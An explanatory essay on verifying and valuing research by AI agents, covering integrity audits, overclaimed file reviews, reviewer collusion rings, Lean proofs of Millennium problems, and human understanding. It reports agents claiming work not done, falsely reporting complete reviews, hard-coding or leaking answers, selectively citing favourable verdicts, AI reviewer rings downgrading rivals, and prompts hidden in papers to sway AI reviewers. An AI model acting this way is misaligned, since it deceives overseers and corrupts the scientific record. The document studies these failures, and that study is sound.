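In a broader audit by Lee and colleagues, ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, proposed fifteen unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and listed the conditions a good follow-up must meet. Nine agents each attempted all fifteen. They received the original papers, code and data, and a task description that stated every condition in full, so they could read the whole measure. None of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed on integrity. In 90 papers the text didn't match the code, in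 85 the reported numbers contradicted the records, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not done. Only two presented hard-coded results as computed.

These appear to be the same 135 papers in which Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced misattributed numbers, since the counts of agents, tasks and passes match.

The figure of 114 is strict because a single defect was enough to fail a paper. If a paper could pass with 90 per cent of the integrity conditions met, 104 would still fail. The figure also counts whole papers, and a failed paper may contain many sound claims. Among the agents, GPT-6 Astra failed on 4 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 11, while the other six failed on all of theirs.

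GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and the agent with the best results. It graded each paper four times, and a condition counted as met if at least three of the four verdicts agreed. Repetition reduces the effect of random variation, but it can't remove a mistake the model makes every time. If Astra overlooks some kind of error when it writes a paper, it may overlook the same kind when it grades one. Astra did fail all its own papers on the scientists' conditions for the research itself, which is some evidence that it didn't simply favour its own work.

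A different judge might have given a different total, but comparing judges is hard. The two that Alfaqeeh and colleagues used had different models, ran in different programs, and had different access to files, so the model might not be the cause of any difference between their verdicts.

A developer that uses its own models to rate its models' work gains from a high rating. It also chooses the judge and the prompt and decides whether to publish the result. The rating may still be accurate, but outsiders can't tell unless they can see the work and have another judge rate it.

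*OmniScientist* (2026) describes a system that relies less on a model's opinion. Python code checks the agent's work at each stage, and the agent can't finish a stage until the code accepts the work or the agent runs out of steps. In 36 runs, two thirds of the rejections concerned how the agent selected results. Typically, the agent had run many analyses and presented a non-significant one as a finding in the draft. Only one rejection concerned the source of a number.

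That last figure seems hard to reconcile with the 85 papers whose numbers contradicted the records. The systems and tasks differed, and the checks may have too. A misattributed number still comes from a real output file, so it could pass one check and fail another.

### Reviews that skip files

An agent's report that it has checked something can also be false. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on twelve models to review collections of files. One task was to vet a set of mathematical proofs before somebody signed them off. All the files fitted within each model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, and the prompts did not pressure the agents to exaggerate.

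The researchers used the record of each run to find out which files the agent had read. They leniently counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line that appeared in no other file. Even so, the agent had missed at least one file entirely in 774 of 1,140 runs, or 68 per cent. It claimed a complete review in 409 of those runs, didn't mention the gap in 213, and admitted it in only 152. The report was therefore misleading in 80 per cent of the incomplete reviews. The researchers had also planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed these about 1.8 times as often as agents that had looked at every file.

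Smyth and colleagues define overclaiming as reporting an action, or a degree of completion, that the agent's own record contradicts. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive, and the agents may have lost track of what they had read. Telling some agents to delegate to subagents improved coverage, but most of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading.

When a fresh agent reviews a result, as in the Purdue runs, the note that the review took place is itself a claim, and Smyth and colleagues' results give a reason to check it. The rate of misleading reports may be different for scientific papers, since their tasks were file reviews, and a language model judged which reports were misleading. But a program can use the logs to determine which files a reviewer opened, so that part of the check needs no judgement.

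### Acceptance by experts and by rivals

Human reviewers can catch things that a verifier misses, but their decisions are noisy. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, twice had two committees judge the same papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions and that a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can exploit this noise by submitting many papers and reporting only the acceptances.

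Kirgis and colleagues therefore tried a more thorough kind of acceptance. They gave the research questions of two unpublished papers to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each question. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the results as they would conference submissions, and rejected both with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One reviewer objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could work. Another run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar failings.

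These reviewers had unusually good independent evidence because they had worked on the same questions for months and had findings that the agents couldn't look up. Their interests were less independent, since they knew that an AI had written the papers, may have preferred their own approach, and were co-authors of the study. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge the risk of bias but consider both papers clearly poor.

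The agents' own reviews support that view up to a point. Each agent could send its finished paper to a subagent that saw only the paper and a review form. This reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the experts' criticisms. But because both papers were bad, nobody can tell whether it recognises bad work or rejects everything. An outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents cited that verdict in their final reports, even though the other reviews were much less favourable. When an agent can choose which verdict to emphasise, its own interests can influence how its work is judged, even if every reviewer is neutral.

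Some developers build AI reviewers that predict the scores human reviewers would give. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* objects that human reviewers rely on limited time and rules of thumb, so their scores aren't a reliable record of the truth. A claim count that uses such an AI as its verifier has another problem. The verifier will tend to repeat human reviewers' mistakes, so a claim that wrongly passes it is more likely to be wrongly accepted as well.

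Reviewers may also have friends among the authors. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Reviews Gate Access*, simulated conferences in which groups of reviewers, called rings, give one another's papers top scores. Suppose a conference has *A* reviewers, each paper gets *R* of them at random, and its author has *m* allies among the other *A* − 1. The expected number of allies reviewing the paper is

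*E* = *Rm* / (*A* − 1),

and the chance of getting at least one can't be higher than *E*. For a ring of 20 in a pool of 10,000, with four reviewers per paper, *E* is 76/9,999, or about 0.8 per cent. An ally's top score changes the decision only for papers near the cutoff, roughly 31 per cent of them. The ring should therefore get about 0.24 per cent of its papers accepted through collusion, and the simulation gave 0.243 per cent.

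Large conferences often let reviewers bid for papers, which removes this protection. If the conference grants each ally's bid with probability *π*, the chance that a paper gets at least one ally is at least

1 − (1 − *π*)^*m*,

however large the pool is. With *π* at 10 per cent, that is 86 per cent for the ring of 20. With *π* at 30 per cent, the simulated ring got 71 per cent of its papers accepted through collusion. To keep the chance of getting an ally below 10 per cent, the conference would have to grant fewer than about 1 in 180 of these bids.

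Rings also have more reason to mark down other people's papers. When a reviewer pushes a good paper below the cutoff, another paper takes its place, and a ring of *k* members has about *k* times as many papers that might benefit as a single author does. Li and colleagues also ran the simulation with language models as reviewers. Under one set of rules, DeepSeek agents in a ring marked down outsiders' papers in 75 per cent of the cases where they could, while agents outside the rings did so in 12 per cent. When the instructions told ring members to care only about their own papers, their rate was still 39 per cent.

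The percentages come from simulations whose prompts listed marking down a rival as an option, so they don't estimate how often real reviewers do it. The result about bidding is more general because it follows from probability. It applies to any community where agents review one another's work and can choose to review claims by other agents from the same developer.

### Checks that run the code

Agents can also be good at finding mistakes. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, the agents in the Purdue runs caught and corrected errors, some of them major, before either researcher looked at the work. This is encouraging, but we can't calculate a detection rate from it, because nobody knows how many errors the agents missed.

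*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) summarises a preprint by Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and others about a larger experiment. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 human laboratories wrote 936 studies, mostly experiments on small language models, and reviewed one another's work. They also kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the files they came from. When agents recomputed headline findings from the saved files, they reproduced every claim they tested.

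Reviewers who only read the papers did much worse. At a journal founded by one laboratory's agents, text-only referees found the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts. But they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because these mentioned the limitation. The journal's editor, also an agent, wrote that these referees could not distinguish a disclosed weakness from a hidden one.

When a credit outage stopped the referees, the editor read the code of three waiting submissions. Within 15 minutes it found a serious mismatch between the code and the claims in each. One program looked up the answer key, one prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and one script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After seeing the editor's warning, another agent found leaked answers in its own study and withdrew it. Accuracy in that study dropped from 91.7 to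 64.6 per cent when the leak was removed.

Recomputing a result from saved files might have missed some of these faults. If a script has already replaced the wrong answers with correct ones, the saved output will match the paper. Someone would have to read the code or run a corrected version to find the fault.

Criticisms from text-only referees were still useful as suggestions for tests. A guest editor turned 276 of them into scripts and ran the scripts on the studies' data. Of the 156 criticisms that the referees had called major, 77 overturned the study's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. The referees had some idea of which problems were serious, but an editor who relied on their opinion alone would have been wrong on about half of the major criticisms and would have overlooked the fifth of the minor ones that overturned a conclusion.

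This evidence supports using agents to compare numbers with outputs and code with a paper's description of it, and to turn objections into tests. It gives much less support for using them to judge what a result means. Of 552 abstracts that reported null results, 68 per cent treated the lack of a significant effect as proof that there was none. Agents also mistook technical faults for discoveries, and in one case they treated thousands of errors from a usage limit as evidence that self-improvement had collapsed. Many of the agents ran on the same model families, and Maier reports that they shared blind spots.

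The same caution applies to the study's comparison with human research. Two Gemini models that read only the text rated the agents' papers about two points out of ten higher for experimental rigour than matched human papers. But in a separate test, all 21 text-only judge set-ups failed a basic check that used text with its words scrambled. The ratings are therefore weak evidence that the agents' work was more rigorous.

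In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) builds a stronger check into the research itself. Before the agent revises its paper, a reviewer from another model family reruns the study from its records. All five reported runs produced papers whose results others could recompute. But the AI reviewers who judged these papers to be at or near the standard of a conference workshop had read only the papers.

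## Why a correct and verified result can still miss the goal

If a verifier passed every true claim and rejected every false one, correlated judges, repeated submissions and hidden flaws could no longer add false claims to the count of accepted claims. The count would still be a poor guide to good research, because each accepted claim adds 1 to it, regardless of the claim's value.

### A hundred routine claims or two deep ones

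Suppose an agent has 100 hours of computing time. It can spend one hour on each of 100 routine claims, such as slightly sharper bounds, or 50 hours on each of two deep claims. Each routine claim is worth 0.1 to the funder, and each deep claim is worth 20.

| Use of the 100 hours | Claim count | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 routine claims | 100 | 10 |
| Two deep claims | 2 | 40 |

The routine work has fifty times the count but a quarter of the value. Every claim in the table is true, so a better verifier would not change these figures.

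If the agent spends *x* hours on deep work and the rest on routine work, its average count is 100 − 0.98*x* and its average value is 10 + 0.3*x*. Moving an hour from deep to routine work therefore raises the count and lowers the value. But an agent with twice the hours, divided in the same way, doubles both. A funder comparing large and small research groups might see count and value rise together and decide to reward the count. The reward would then change how each group divided its hours, and any such change that raises the count lowers the value.

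Deep work can also fail. If each 50-hour attempt succeeds with probability *p*, two attempts are worth 40*p* on average, which is more than the routine work's 10 when *p* is above a quarter. If *p* is a third, the deep work is worth about 13 on average, but the agent has a 44 per cent chance of ending up with no claims.

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled the general problem in 1991. In their model, a worker divides effort between several tasks, some of which the employer can measure much better than others. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, higher pay for the easily measured tasks draws effort away from the rest. The employer may then do better to pay a flat wage, even though it gives the worker less reason to try hard at any task. One of their examples is paying teachers by test scores, which can draw time away from whatever the tests leave out.

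If a funder pays the same for every claim, an hour of routine work earns fifty times as much as an hour of deep work. Paying more than fifty times as much for a deep claim would reverse the incentive, but somebody would have to decide which claims are deep, and for a new result that can take years. For an AI agent, the closest equivalent to a flat wage is to record how many claims it makes without using that count to train agents or choose between them.

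### Problems that come with a number

The same pressure can affect which questions researchers ask. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) blames the McNamara fallacy, in which institutions measure what is easy to measure, ignore the rest and eventually deny that it exists. Machine learning needs a number to optimise and often a lot of data, so it suits questions that provide both.

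One example is the search for solid electrolytes, the materials that carry ions inside a solid-state battery. A program can look for materials with high conductivity, but a usable electrolyte must also stay stable where it meets other materials, and factories must be able to make it. No single computable objective covers all these requirements. At present, people decide which property matters most, and the AI system is built around their choice. The main criticism is therefore that AI distorts the judgement of the people who select problems.

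Bisht and colleagues cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers, which found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. AI adoption was also associated with a 4.63 per cent fall in the range of topics studied. The fall is modest, and scientists who use AI may differ from those who don't in other ways, but a narrower range is what one would expect if people chose problems to suit AI.

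Bisht and colleagues largely exempt mathematics because a proof assistant accepts a proof or reports the error within seconds. This makes mathematics the fairest place to test the claim count. If a count of checked theorems still misses much of what mathematicians want, unreliable verifiers can't be the main reason.

### Tao's five goals

In *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, asks what mathematicians want from solving problems. The essay grew out of a public lecture he gave in July 2026. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that AI tools will soon handle a reasonable fraction of research-level mathematics.

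Tao first states the goal as solving as many unsolved problems as possible. Anyone who pursued only that would produce many wrong solutions, and mathematicians with public email addresses already regularly receive supposed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis. His second version therefore requires people to verify the solutions.

An AI tool can meet that requirement with a long, correct proof that nobody understands, not even the person who asked for it. The online database of Erdős problems already holds dozens of AI-generated proofs. A substantial number of them have had no expert volunteer to vouch for them, and some of the people who submitted them say they aren't qualified to do so. The third version adds that the mathematical community must be able to understand the result.

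A correct and readable proof may still have no effect on its field. Other mathematicians have to absorb it and use it in their own work, so Tao's fourth version adds digestion and acceptance. Even then, the result may survive only in its original form. Over the years, mathematicians restate an important theorem more generally, find a better proof and connect it to related results, until it reaches the textbooks. Tao's fifth version, labelled "final attempt?", includes this last stage, which he considers the most valuable.

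The claim count covers the second of these goals and some version of the fourth. It leaves out clear communication and the slow work of putting a result into its best form.

Tao thinks this mattered less in the past because the goals of mathematics tended to advance together, so one goal could stand in for the rest. Somebody who solved a hard problem often had to invent a technique, which other people then gathered around and students learned. Tao gives two reasons why AI is particularly likely to separate these goals and trigger Goodhart's law. First, generative AI optimises for output that looks satisfactory, which makes it unusually good at finding gaps between a measure and what it stands for. Second, the AI industry has a financial interest in achievements that it can demonstrate and quote, and these tend to be the ones mathematicians have used as proxies.

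The technical reason applies less to proofs that Lean checks than to exposition, because Lean rejects arguments that merely look right and exposition has no such checker. The economic reason applies to both.

Too much polish can also make exposition worse. When people write proofs, the parts they found hard usually leave traces, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, that show readers where to slow down. AI editing can remove these traces along with the typos, so that the routine steps and the hard ones look equally easy. The text is then, in Tao's words, "easy to read and hard to learn from". He recalls struggling through a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain and coming to understand Bourgain's way of thinking as a result. This is one exceptional reader's experience, and many students would have given up, but it suggests that training models to write whatever readers find smoothest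 could make their proofs less instructive.

### One theorem, perhaps two proofs

Three weeks after the date on Tao's essay, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the speed can become infinite if a smooth outside force acts on a fluid at rest, and that this settles the problem under one of the institute's official formulations. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the result into Lean and verify it. OpenAI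 says it will not claim the prize.

The written proof has 166 pages and the Lean version has 616,000 lines. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026), a mathematician's polemic against such proofs, notes that soon after the announcement nobody had publicly claimed to have read the whole paper. Within a week, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had published a declaration, and the Clay institute had said that the problem had "apparently been settled". In Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*, the mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink doubted that anyone had completely verified the proof, "certainly not on the human side".

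The Lean check does not necessarily verify the written proof. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that the Lean proof and the written proof differ. An AI system that translates a proof into Lean succeeds when Lean accepts the result, and it can achieve this by writing a different proof of the same theorem.

In one example, a user gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and asked for the argument in Lean. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², but the correct factors are (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). The model returned a correct proof with the correct factors, and Lean accepted it. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof might have believed that the original argument was sound.

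The mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof are more technical. One lemma in OpenAI's paper bounds a function and its derivatives up to order *m* using the derivatives of another function up to order *m* + 4. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs derivatives up to order *m* + 5, so it establishes less than the paper claims. In another place, the paper and the code differ in both the bound and the argument for it. Bastounis and colleagues accept that Lean has established the theorem and do not claim that the paper is wrong, but they conclude that the written argument needs the same scrutiny as any other. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI responded that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

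Lean has checked only a weaker version of the lemma. This hardly affects a count of verified claims, because the theorem is one claim and it passed, but it matters to a mathematician who wants to use the lemma elsewhere. The reusable parts of a long proof are often its lemmas and methods, and here nobody has fully checked them.

### Open problems as a benchmark

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts from an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results, and that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Many of the proofs have Lean versions, and OpenAI warned that some of the others might have issues.

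The day after releasing 722 papers, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Those 17 are about 2 per cent of the total, but they reflect only the faults that people found almost at once. A company representative said that OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, which cites Retraction Watch. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the independent mathematicians who advised the company on the release have not endorsed the findings.

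OpenAI's account of how it made the papers is also hard to check. The company told reporters that a single agent wrote nearly every paper from a single prompt, but did not release the prompts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, says in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results.

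Even if all 722 manuscripts were correct, some would fail to meet Tao's third goal. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who found one of his favourite problems among those that OpenAI claimed to have solved. He found the paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. If the proof is correct, it adds as much to the claim count as a proof he could have learned from.

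OpenAI treated both projects partly as tests of its models. It says the September work was meant to evaluate a new model on all the open Millennium problems, and The Free Press Journal reports that the company expanded its mathematical evaluations after scores on existing benchmarks reached their ceiling.

Open problems are useful tests because no model can have memorised an answer that nobody knows, and the best models have nearly exhausted the older sets of problems. But mathematicians prize a famous problem partly for what they expect to learn by solving it. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* quotes a March interview in which Tao said that one reason to value the Riemann hypothesis is that a proof would almost certainly need a new kind of mathematics, or a link between fields that nobody had connected before. Solving the problem was a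 proxy for finding the new idea. A developer that wants the solution for its own sake has no particular reason to prefer a proof that contains such an idea, or to make the idea clear if there is one.

### The position in late November 2026

On 26 October OpenAI announced that a model had proved the existence half of another Millennium problem, this one about Yang–Mills theory, the equations behind the standard description of three of the four fundamental forces. A committee of five physicists said on 10 November that it was satisfied, but Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes its members as saying "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof.

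On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof, which he worked on with Anthropic's model Claude, is 17 million lines of Lean. He admits that he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* (2026) reports his warning that his own summary of them "might make zero sense". The same day, Alpöge also released a 79-page paper on Navier–Stokes, written with Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. They claim that a fluid's speed can become infinite with no outside force, which would be a stronger result than OpenAI's.

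| Result | Confirmed so far | Not yet confirmed | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with a force | Lean accepts a proof of the theorem | The argument in the written paper | Bastounis and colleagues |
| The 722 manuscripts | Lean accepts many of the proofs | Many of the rest | Fakti |
| Yang–Mills existence | The physicists found that the Lean statement matches the problem | The written proof, which is still unpublished | Mint |
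| Riemann hypothesis | Independent mathematicians ran several proof checkers, which accepted every step | Whether the Lean statement is the real hypothesis | Understanding AI, Hindustan Times |
| Navier–Stokes without a force | Nothing by anyone outside the team | The whole proof, including a numerical certificate that the team has not released | Hindustan Times |

Understanding AI writes that the Riemann proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs. That leaves out the possibility that the Lean statement doesn't match the real hypothesis, and nobody outside the team had reported comparing the two. James Maynard of the University of Oxford is nevertheless 98 or 99 per cent confident in the result.

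### The value of knowing that something is true

The Riemann proof is also the best argument for using a result before anyone understands it. Many published theorems assume that the hypothesis is true, and Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains that a proof would establish all of them. Mathematicians need to know only that the hypothesis is true to use those theorems, even if nobody can explain the proof's 17 million lines.

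Gusev and Bernal Neira judge a result by whether it is correct, new and useful, so they could rate a proof very highly before anyone has explained it. A laboratory that needs a good catalyst, or an engineer who needs a valid bound, may not need a deeper explanation.

But knowing only that a theorem is true is worth more in some cases than in others. Physicists trusted Yang–Mills theory long before October because its predictions match experiments extremely well. In Mint's report, Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, calls the existence proof "a very important milestone" but doubts that it will change how physicists work. Much of the proof's value may therefore depend on whether people can learn from its argument.

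In the example of the 100 hours, suppose that a deep result's value of 20 consists of 5 for knowing that it is true and 15 for its method. Two deep results that nobody can explain are then worth 10, no more than the hundred routine claims. For the Riemann hypothesis, knowing that it is true may be worth much more than 5. A funder who responded to the original example by counting only famous problems would still miss the value of the method.

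Defenders of unexplained proofs can also reply that explanation often comes later. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, gives a historical example, although he uses it to argue that mathematics is about more than proving theorems. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves polynomial equations of degree five or higher. Évariste Galois then explained solvability through the symmetries of an equation's solutions. Mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's proof, while Galois's ideas transformed algebra. Abel's proof evidently did not prevent Galois's better explanation. But a count of proved claims would not rise when the same impossibility was proved again, however much more the second proof explained.

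Tao takes a stricter view than Gusev and Bernal Neira. He proposes that a result stay unpublished unless its authors can show that they could give a clear, correct, expert-level talk on it. By that rule the Riemann proof isn't ready to publish, even if Lean has established the theorem beyond reasonable doubt. Authors who use AI can still meet this standard. Gamburd recounts that after Alpöge and Buckmaster used AI in earlier work on fluid equations, Buckmaster explained the main ideas to Tao in a half-hour phone call. The disagreement would shrink if journals could list a theorem as established but unexplained. Other people could then rely on it, and whoever explained it later would still have something to publish.

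### Whether authors can produce acceptance themselves

Tao regards acceptance as a safeguard, because it "cannot be optimized purely by the authors and their tools". An episode from October 2025 supports him. An OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that "open" there meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. The researchers then admitted their mistake, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. The solutions would have passed a proof checker, and it took an informed outsider to point out that they weren't new.

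Tao uses "acceptance" to mean that other mathematicians digest a result and work with it. A claim count has to record something more visible, such as publication, citation or an endorsement, and authors have more influence over these. Some have tried to sway AI reviewers directly with prompts that ended up in published papers, according to the headline of Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. Citations are also easy to produce in bulk. If each of 722 manuscripts cited ten of the others, the release would contain 7,220 citations even if no one outside the company had read any of it.

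The Yang–Mills endorsement is a less clear-cut case. OpenAI convened the committee, and the public could not read the written proof while the committee deliberated. Nothing suggests that the physicists were lenient, and they had said they wanted to be convinced before releasing the proof. Still, they based their verdict on the Lean proof and a check that its statement matched the problem, so the verdict added little independent evidence about the written argument. A developer that chooses its judges and controls what everyone else can see has some influence over whether its work is accepted, even if it does nothing dishonest.

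Authors can also seek acceptance in ways that help everyone. Tao encourages them to describe their insights and false starts, and OpenAI has promised better exposition and citations in future releases, as well as money for workshops on major AI results. Independent readers do accept good work. In the second round of First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on unpublished research problems, expert referees who judged both exposition and correctness gave at least one system a passing grade on seven of ten problems. But a workshop also directs attention to its sponsor's results, and people without a sponsor may wait longer for readers, even if their work is equally good.

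Tao's claim therefore holds as long as people outside the author's control decide what to read and use. It would fail in a community where one developer's agents wrote, reviewed and cited most of the papers. Authors have the least influence over the last stage, when a result enters the textbooks, because that takes broad agreement over many years. A funder choosing between agents this year can't wait for that, and authors have the most influence over the earlier signs of acceptance.

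## What understanding is and how it might be measured

Two weeks after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, mathematicians believed it was correct but had learned very little from it, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University who uses AI in his own research, thought the proof could help the field after serious rewriting, but said for now the paper "doesn't teach us much". Mathematicians had wanted deeper insight into the equations as well as a yes or no answer. According to Buckmaster, such insight would probably provide new tools for studying complicated flows, which could lead to better models of turbulence and aircraft lift.

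In a 1994 essay quoted at the start of Avigad's *Mathematical Understanding* (2026), the mathematician William Thurston denied that mathematicians are trying to meet "some abstract production quota of definitions, theorems and proofs". He measured success by whether the work "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively about mathematics". Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calls theorems, proofs and refutations the countable residue of mathematical work, and human understanding its product. A claim count adds up the residue. Measuring understanding instead requires a clearer idea of what it is and who is supposed to have it.

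### Knowledge and understanding

People can know something because a reliable source told them. Suppose a mathematician tells a friend that the first *n* odd numbers always add up to *n*². The friend now knows this and can use it. To understand it, the friend might picture a square of dots that grows by one row and one column at a time. Going from a 3 × 3 square to a 4 × 4 square takes 7 more dots, and each new border needs two more dots than the last. Somebody who sees this can also work out the sum of the first *n* even numbers. Each is one more than the corresponding odd number, so they add up to *n*² + *n*.

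In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) use this distinction to argue that people should keep doing science even if AI does it better. They imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly but never explains why. They think people should use its answers, but that nobody could say why a new vaccine worked, or carry on if the oracle disappeared. They assume that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than human researchers, so their argument doesn't depend on AI making mistakes.

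The philosopher Finnur Dellsén argues that science progresses when scientists come to grasp how to correctly explain or predict more of the world. A rival view holds that progress is the accumulation of knowledge, so every correct result from an AI agent counts as progress once somebody has verified it. On Dellsén's view, the result counts only once people can use it, for example to explain a case they couldn't explain before. Another philosopher, Henk de Regt, ties understanding to the skills of the scientists who have it. His account is useful for measurement because other people can observe whether someone has a skill.

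In a passage that Gamburd quotes, Henri Poincaré wrote that to understand a theory, one must know the reasons for choosing a route as well as that no obstacle blocks it. A proof checker confirms that the route is clear, but it doesn't compare it with other routes or record why anybody would have thought of it.

### Whose understanding

An agent, a reader and a research community can differ in what they understand, so testing one may reveal nothing about the others. Gamburd describes a test that the mathematician Peter Sarnak proposed for theorem-proving systems. The system would receive the Ramanujan conjecture as Ramanujan stated it and would have to determine whether it is true without access to outside data or theory. Sarnak expects any system to fail, because the known proofs of such theorems rely on the abstract theories through which mathematicians understand and communicate ideas.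 But if a system passed, he writes, people would know that statements of great interest are true without understanding why.

Conversely, an agent that understood nothing could still write a text from which people learn. Researchers would have to test readers to find out whether they had learned from it. They could give one group a theorem and another group the same theorem with the agent's explanation, then ask both groups questions they had not seen. If the first group answered 45 per cent correctly and the second 60 per cent, the explanation would have raised the score by 15 percentage points. Testing a third group that read an expert's explanation would show how much room for improvement remained.

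In Heidari and Mohseni's view, a community's understanding matters most. No one person has to understand everything, but the human members must understand every part between them, and the community must be able to check and contest the result. It must also pass that ability on. Suppose a long proof has ten parts, with one expert on each. If each expert independently has a 5 per cent chance of leaving the field in a given year, the chance that every part still has an expert at the end of the year is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. With two experts on each part, it is about 98 per cent.

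Heidari and Mohseni distinguish three dimensions of this understanding:

- Comprehension is people's ability to explain a result's claims, assumptions, methods and limitations.
- Critical assessment is their ability to challenge the result and, when necessary, reject it.
- Capability retention is the community's ability to keep doing the work without depending wholly on a particular AI system.

They think heavy reliance on AI erodes critical assessment and capability retention most easily. In one experiment they cite, people who learned a new programming library with AI assistance were later worse at debugging and understood the concepts less well, without having saved a significant amount of time. A manager who looked only at the finished programs might not have noticed these effects.

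Heidari and Mohseni argue that the community must be human, even though scientists have always relied on experts whose work they can't check themselves, and an AI system could also explain and criticise results. Their first reason is that other people can question a human expert and hold that expert to account, whereas current AI systems have no professional reputation to lose. Their second is that a society can contest and correct the claims it acts on only if its members understand them. Someone who values an AI system's understanding for its own sake could reject human understanding as the aim. But that aim suits the people who pay for research and have to live with the consequences, since they may need to find out that a system they rely on is wrong.

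### Verified findings and understood findings

Heidari and Mohseni call a finding verified if somebody has checked it by methods the community accepts. This test is looser than the one for the claim count, because validation by a finding's own authors is allowed, as well as replication and formal proof. An understood finding is a verified finding that members of the community can also explain, defend and contest.

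The share of verified findings that people understand will fall if AI produces findings faster than people can absorb them. Suppose people understand all 1,000 verified findings in a field. AI then adds 100 a month, and people can absorb 20 a month. After a year, people understand 1,240 of the 2,200 findings, or 56 per cent, and the share will keep falling towards 20 per cent. Heidari and Mohseni treat the gap between verified and understood findings as one indicator of how much a field depends on AI, and they leave each field to decide how large a gap to accept.

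They propose four rules for managing it:

- Labelling: a paper that reports a result found by AI states whether any human can explain why it holds.
- Dependence: an argument that relies on a finding nobody understands says so.
- Building understanding: funders pay for the work of explaining verified findings, and institutions give credit for it.
- Priority: this work starts with findings whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse, findings that many others rely on, and findings that affect which questions people pursue or what results mean for them.

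These rules allow people to use a result before anybody understands it. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a complete account of how it works, and they still use lithium without one. Heidari and Mohseni would even let researchers skip trying to understand a result during an investigation if the stakes were exceptional. The people affected, or their representatives, would have to decide this democratically, the researchers would have to disclose it, and the results would get priority for later explanation. Heidari and Mohseni admit that explaining results that already work uses money and time that could go to finding new ones.

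Two weeks after its Navier–Stokes announcement, OpenAI set up an independent group of mathematicians to help review and share its results. NPR reports that the group will not advise the company on the pace of its mathematical work. In the example above, such a group might help people work through more findings each month, but it would have no say over the 100 that arrive.

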